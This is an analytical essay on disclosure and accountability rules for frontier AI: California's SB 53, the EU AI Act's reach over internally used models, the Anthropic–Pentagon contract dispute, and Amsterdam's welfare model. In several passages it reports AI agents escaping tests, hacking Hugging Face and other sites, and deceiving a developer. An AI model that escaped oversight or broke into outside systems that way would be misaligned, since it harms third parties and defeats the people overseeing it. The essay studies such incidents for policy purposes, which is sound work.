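Release is a convenient trigger for reporting because companies already test models and write system cards at that point. But the weeks before a launch are hectic, and safety staff will be under pressure to rush a report that the launch depends on. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that periodic reports avoid this incentive. A report triggered by release also comes too late for the risks of internal use, and a model that stays inside the company never triggers one. A release trigger may encourage developers to keep models internal, and it can lead staff to think that the danger starts at release.

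The start of internal use is closer to when the risk begins. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guidance on internal use, by Maheshwari and colleagues, gives a common format for reports under the California, New York and EU rules. It recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including an argument that this use is safe. Developers would report indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence.

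There are three practical objections. Staff want to use a better model immediately, so the pressure to rush could be greater than before a release. Developers retrain models continually, and each would have to decide when a change had become substantial. Companies would also resist announcing products that they might not release for months. A confidential report would meet the last objection, but the public would still have to wait for the information.

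Reporting on fixed dates makes the work calmer and covers models that never go on sale, but it delays information. If a company reports at the end of March on a model its staff began using in early January, the report describes almost three months of risk that people have already faced. In effect, regulators have to treat evidence about one model as evidence about the next. That is reasonable while progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, such as enough to handle any model the company might train in the next six months. If AI begins to speed up AI research considerably, that margin shrinks and reports need to come more often.

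SB 53's quarterly duty is also weak because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, and must follow that framework, so it cannot simply skip the assessments, but it can commit to modest ones. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments rewards companies for doing fewer or weaker ones unless the law sets minimum requirements.

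A short confidential notice at the start of internal use, followed by a full report on fixed dates, would avoid much of the rush and delay. Regulators would know that a more powerful model was in use and could ask for the full report early if the notice worried them.

### The first year

The first well-known dispute under SB 53 was over whether OpenAI had followed its own published safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under that framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

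OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said tests and expert judgement had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

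The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint, and other developers got no ruling on how precisely they had to follow their own frameworks. Outsiders could still make a detailed accusation because the law had made OpenAI's promises public and binding, but they had no comparable way to check the confidential reports.

Legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also expressed doubts at the August hearing, saying it was "no secret" that when SB 53 passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Because reports are confidential and developers file nothing if they see no qualifying incident, the public can't tell from a lack of visible reports whether developers are complying.

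On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, after opposing earlier versions of it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, but probably not the false murder tip or the German wiki, which anyone could edit. It also leaves out a break-in confined to OpenAI's own network.

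Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. Others saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said the cost of such monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Legislators could reduce that burden on smaller companies by applying the revenue threshold to the new duty. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models this way without a change in the law.

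On September 18, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incident that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent ones. The order also revived the idea of a shutdown mechanism from SB 1047. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

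*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November 10 report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. It calls on California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It also stresses early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials sort incident information. This defence depends on the law producing evidence, but its incident rule, which has not clearly applied to any of the year's breakouts, has so far supplied little.

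The state published its own recommendations eight days later. They include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The main proposals would require the legislature to change the law.

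### What a member of the public can do

Both developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the state portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and SB 53 does not require it to reply. Anyone filing a report must also explain why the incident qualifies. The volunteer who cleaned up the German wiki could have described the strange messages but could hardly have shown that a model had deceived its developer.

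A person can read a company's framework and transparency reports, compare them with its conduct, and complain to the attorney general, as the Midas Project did. The transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but the law does not require the developer to answer. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum that can impose consequences, but the public cannot force the attorney general to open a case or to explain a decision not to.

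Employees are in a stronger position than outsiders. SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on any investigation, which outsiders who complain have no right to receive.

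The confidential reports can help the public indirectly if Cal OES or the attorney general passes them to legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law. This arrangement resembles the small oversight committee that Mokrosinska proposed for state secrets, except that officials decide whether legislators see anything. It does not help a company or website owner who needs a warning now.

There are good reasons to keep attack methods and unrepaired flaws out of public reports. It is harder to justify withholding the number of incident reports, the type of each incident and how long the developer took to discover it. Cal OES could include some of this in its annual report, but there are so few large developers that readers might guess which company an anonymised entry described. If the first report lists no incidents, readers will need to know how many events Cal OES heard about from developers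 or the public and judged to be below the threshold. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to publish that number.

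## The EU AI Act: duties for models that are never released

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is a product law, and most of its rules apply once a company offers something on the European market. But developers of the most powerful models also have duties that may begin during training. Lawyers disagree about whether those duties cover a model the developer never releases.

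### What developers must do

The strictest rules for model developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can do a wide range of tasks and are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum revenue for the developer.

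Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, ai-act-law.eu). Companies plan their computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

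Under Article 55, the developer has continuing duties to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model and its hardware from intruders. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads to even one death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require that the model deceived its developer.

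These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to Dipshan's *'General Purpose' AI Providers Must Now Comply With EU AI Act*.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify how long an "undue" delay is or what a good risk assessment contains. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, provides much of this detail for companies that choose to sign it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act.

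Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives it to the AI Office. Before placing a model on the market, it must write a Model Report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has grounds to believe those reasons no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets.

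The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

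The five-day deadline could have mattered in July. OpenAI knew by July 6 that its agents had exploited a software flaw while compromising the company's own network. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by July 11, the day the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

The Next Web notes that the German wiki incident is hard to classify as either a security breach or serious harm.

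### The powers now in force

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, too late for the dispute over Mythos. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the recent AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers.

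The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees, including to the weights and source code, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. OpenAI set the questions for the investigators from METR and Redwood, but a developer could not do this for these evaluators. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

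The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers of this in September. A recall achieves nothing if the model was never on the market, so the power to require safeguards is more useful for internal models. One such safeguard, which Trinity College Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit suggested in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), is to cut off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problem. He also warned that a company can say it has shut down one model and carry on with another. The unit responsible for this work had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web.

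### Whether internal use counts

The dispute starts with the Act's different rules for models and systems. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company "placing on the market" a general-purpose model in the Union. For an AI system, such as a model connected to tools and an interface, the Act also applies to "putting into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use". Read literally, the Act covers a system that a company runs for itself in Europe but not the model inside it. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

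*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read Article 2 as covering internal deployment and tests them against the exemptions. It answers the literal reading with recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. The memorandum argues that a frontier developer that uses a model internally has almost always given it tools and permissions, and so has built a system.

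Kwon and Casper adopt this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company. On scope, their paper mostly supports the view that internal models are regulated, though it is often useful to people who think such models escape regulation.

Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This is probably the best wording for anyone who wants to regulate unreleased frontier models. However, a recital helps to interpret a law's articles and cannot override them, and Article 2(1)(a) still requires that a model be placed on the market.

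A developer could also rely on two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this fits a model built to study safety, but not one that speeds up work on commercial products. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. On their reading, this exemption ends when internal deployment begins, so the Act would cover a model that writes the company's code every day but not one still in a sealed test.

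That distinction is awkward for the Commission because the agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a laboratory test probably does not count as real-world testing just because the agents escaped.

The loopholes that worry Kwon and Casper most would remain even if the Act applied to unreleased models. The Code ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market, so for an internal model they expect the AI Office to receive mainly the framework, a "high-level description" of the company's processes. This seems hard to reconcile with their use of recital 97, since a model that counts as placed on the market should need a report. Developers also decide which changes are material, and a long series of small updates might never trigger a new assessment. Officials cannot ask for documents about a model they have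 not heard of. They would learn of it from the notice under Article 52, but a developer that believes the Act does not apply will not send one.

The opposing view has gained support since the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report found that an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the intrusion, and Andrš (2026) starts from that finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. She argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act's scope because it stays in-house, and considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, which often happens through internal deployment. She claims only that such models may fall under the Act. The "own use" definition and recital 97 support that claim, but they do not show that every internal model is bound.

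The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) records the same position a year earlier. This explains when the duties begin for a model that will be put on the market, but not why they apply to one that never will be. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

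### An example

Suppose a Californian company learns on January 4, 2027 that its next model will need 10^26 computing operations. It starts training on February 1. From June 1 it uses the finished model only on its own American servers, where the model checks and installs updates for a cloud service that European hospitals rent. The company has signed the Code and never offers the model to anyone else.

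If only a real market launch counts, the company owes the Commission nothing for this model. If internal use counts, the duties would look like this:

| Duty | When it applies | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | By January 18 | Perhaps the model's name on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models |
| Testing, risk assessment and security | From February 1 | Nothing directly |
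| Model Report | Before June 1 | A summary, if the Code's condition for publishing one is met |
| Summary of training content | By June 1 | The summary |
| EU representative | Before June 1 | Little or nothing |
| First report, if an update seriously and irreversibly disrupts a hospital | Two days after the company learns of the model's involvement | Nothing |

The June dates assume that starting to use the system counts as placing the model on the market. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that a company outside the EU must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market.

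However, the company has a good argument that Article 3(11) does not apply, because it concerns own use "in the Union" and the company uses the system in California. Article 2(1)(c) does cover foreign companies if people in the Union use the output, but it was written for AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. The hospitals' use of the output therefore helps bring the system under the Act, but does not clearly trigger the duties attached to the model. The Omnibus has also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The case against the company would be stronger if some of its engineers used the system from Dublin.

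Recital 97's exemption for internal processes would not cover the company, because the model is essential to a service it sells. But even on the broadest reading of the Act, nobody has to warn the hospitals that an unreleased model is changing their software, so they would probably learn of a fault only after it affected them.

### What outsiders can ask for

Article 78 requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code. Under the implementing regulation, a developer facing a possible fine can ask to see the case file, but only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. No one else can ask to see it, including a company that the developer's agents have hacked.

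Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under a separate 2001 law. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The applicant can challenge a refusal in court or complain to the European Ombudsman. A narrow request has a better chance of success. For example, a request could ask only for the date when OpenAI filed its incident report about the German wiki. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed the report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date would show whether OpenAI had reported promptly, and it seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

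Companies that build a model into their own systems, which the Act calls "downstream providers", have a formal right under Article 89 to complain about the model's developer. An unreleased model has no outside downstream providers. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. A volunteer whose website an AI agent has taken over can write to the AI Office, which does not have to open a case.

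Suing is no easier, because the Act creates no right to compensation and victims have to rely on other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market or enters service after December 9, 2026, but it compensates individuals, not companies. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Gori asked whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough when an AI product leaves its maker's control, or whether regulators should examine what the maker did to prevent it. Approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers, but they would first have to show that the Act covered the model.

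Civil society groups have more access to officials than they have legal power. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on November 16 the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. The AI Office briefed the forum on its enforcement work and on the automation of AI research. The forum can only advise, so Bovens would call this participation.

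### The first investigations

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests after their agents had hacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers objected that the research exemption put testing beyond the Act's reach.

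The Commission evidently disagrees, at least about reporting. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report on that incident but may not require reports on future ones.

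In the Hugging Face case, the Commission may be able to avoid the hardest question, which is what the Act requires for internal models. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved, was on the European market, OpenAI had duties for it regardless of the answer. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU. If an attack involved only the research model, the Commission could not avoid the question this way.

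*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the AI Office had not publicly demanded access to an unreleased model, ordered limits on its use or fined its developer.

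## Military use of AI models: contract terms argued over in public

When the US military buys an AI model, the contract sets some of the limits on how the military may use it. The public rarely sees these contracts, but in early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) argued publicly over the terms of theirs. The Department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department.

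### How the negotiation became public

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter a model after delivering it.

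In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged emails and draft clauses in private. The disagreement became public gradually. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring all the Department's AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and the same month Amodei published an essay warning about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Journalists reported the rest from unnamed sources, and accounts of the terms differed. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, whereas Amodei later listed only two exceptions.

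On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Two days later, Amodei made the threats public and refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that frontier models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The statement served Anthropic's interest in winning support, but citizens could also learn from it about a gap in the law to raise with Congress.

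The Department had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the latest contract language would allow the safeguards to be "disregarded at will". Readers could not tell which side was describing the clause fairly without seeing its text.

In a post on his social media platform on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, which Anthropic received only after suing.

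### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of those posts. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, listed three "red lines" and quoted some of the contract. On March 2 the company added wording on surveillance.

| Use | Red line OpenAI announced | Contract wording published February 28 | Added March 2 |
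|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Nothing |
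| Other high-stakes decisions | No automated decisions such as "social credit" | No taking over decisions where the same authorities require human approval | Nothing |

The red lines were absolute, but the contract clauses depended on other rules, some of which the Department writes itself. OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes could not loosen its restrictions. In the published clauses, however, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date that would fix a particular version.

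The agreement also relied on technical limits. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These terms would give OpenAI a better view of military use than Anthropic had. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, although a networked weapon could in principle take instructions from a remote model.

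Amodei was the harshest critic on record, but he was also a competitor who had just lost the government's business. In a memo to staff, which The Information published on March 4, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies". His criticism in an earlier public statement was more useful, because he identified purchased data as a way around existing surveillance law. Four days after that statement, OpenAI's new wording prohibited deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

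OpenAI said it had made the change to express its principles as clearly as possible. It did not mention pressure from critics, users or staff, so its statement doesn't show whether they had any effect. But because OpenAI had published the original clause, anyone could see that it did not mention purchased data. The revision still covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, which leaves the military room to collect information about Americans while looking for something else. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI did not promise to publish any such agreement.

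OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its contract, which it called the "relevant language". It had an interest in choosing clauses that would reassure people, and outsiders cannot check whether other parts of the contract qualify them. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, who said OpenAI and xAI had both accepted the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said its contract had stronger guarantees than Anthropic's original one, and that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal. Outsiders would need the full contract and the drafts Anthropic rejected to tell whether Anthropic was offered the same terms.

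### The court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will do something similar. Challenges under that law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court blocked the government's measures on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case.

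On August 27, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, after the formal designation, he still sent Amodei contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

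The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Some evidence supports this. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract terms. But the dispute was already in the news by then, and the complaints about publicity in the memo are hard to explain if publicity did not matter.

The lawsuit also produced much of the best public evidence about the negotiation, including the private emails and Michael's memo. It became public because Anthropic refused the Department's terms and could afford to sue, whereas a supplier that accepts the terms creates no such record.

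Anthropic's win in California did not restore its military business. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist a week later, according to Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The Department was due to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

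On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing government tasks. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure whether the model would work as needed. He held that the Department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not to punish its views on AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

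The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, because a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 Act without being an enemy. The judges also read the facts differently. Judge Lin had looked at one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. On the overseas operation, the government relied on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, but the record before her did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The public therefore cannot judge one of the main reasons for excluding the company.

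On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggest that it had different threats in mind. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

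### Who should decide on military use

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a kind of surveillance, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its two limits or can repeal them. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

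Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects on practical grounds to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can hardly wait for such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

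The need for reliable tools is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed the Department was free to do so. But that need does not justify Hegseth's original order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

"Any lawful use" is also a less democratic standard than it sounds. The law may permit a practice only because legislators never considered what AI would make possible, as Amodei argued about purchased data. Some rules on autonomous weapons are Department policy, which officials can change without a vote in Congress. Voters who want tighter rules need to know roughly what the military plans to do with the models, and they cannot learn that from a contract that permits every lawful use.

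Negotiating in private has some advantages. Lin described the emails between Amodei and Michael as consistently respectful, and a quiet deal might have preserved both limits. But the public would have had to trust the parties' account of it. Publishing the use restrictions in every military AI contract would reveal no targets or operations, and would nearly pass Gutmann and Thompson's test for government secrecy. A congressional committee could then check in private whether the military was complying.

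Suppliers will be reluctant to support such openness if it puts them at risk. If Lin is right about the motive, the Department punished Anthropic mainly for going public, and other companies have reason to stay quiet. According to Katsas, a company may speak freely but can lose its military business for refusing a contract term. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such treatment would discourage professional debate.

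### Whether the people affected could object

The people the limits would protect had no part in either negotiation. OpenAI says the Department plans to form a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the Department's own policy and operational staff. The announcement does not mention civil liberties groups or members of Congress.

They could not challenge the outcome in court either. The 2018 Act allows a petition only from a party that the government has notified of an exclusion, which in practice means the supplier. Others could offer the court arguments in amicus briefs, but filing one does not give them the right to demand documents or appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers, investors and Catholic theologians.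 When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. That comparison left out anyone the military might watch or target. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the limits, since the Department could buy from a company that did not ask for them.

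Customers had more influence, though many used it to protect themselves. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they had fears and doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

An American who suspected the military of using AI to track them would struggle to prove it. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and OpenAI's cleared staff could not freely discuss classified work with outsiders. OpenAI could end the contract if it found a violation, but the person under surveillance might never hear about it.

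People outside the United States had even less protection. The limits on surveillance cover only Americans or "U.S. persons", a term that includes permanent residents, and Amodei expressly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A ban on autonomous weapons might save a civilian abroad from a software error, but that civilian can't vote in American elections and has no right to enforce the contract.

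## Amsterdam's welfare model and Canada's AI register: what disclosure let people do

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had more say than the people affected by the military AI contracts. Their representatives heard about a model for screening benefit applications more than a year before the city used it on live ones, and advised the city to abandon it. Outsiders rarely get that much notice of a frontier model. Canada's federal government has published a register of more than 400 AI systems, but the register gives the people affected by those systems much less information they can act on.

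### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

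In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The model scored how likely an application was to need investigation, using 15 facts such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and staff still made the final decision on benefits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

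The city had reason to be careful, because an algorithm had played a part in the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check's developers chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each fact affects a score, and they did not use gender or nationality as inputs.

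### Who heard about the model, and when

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The staff explained the model's purpose, its data, the bias analysis and how the model would change their work. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

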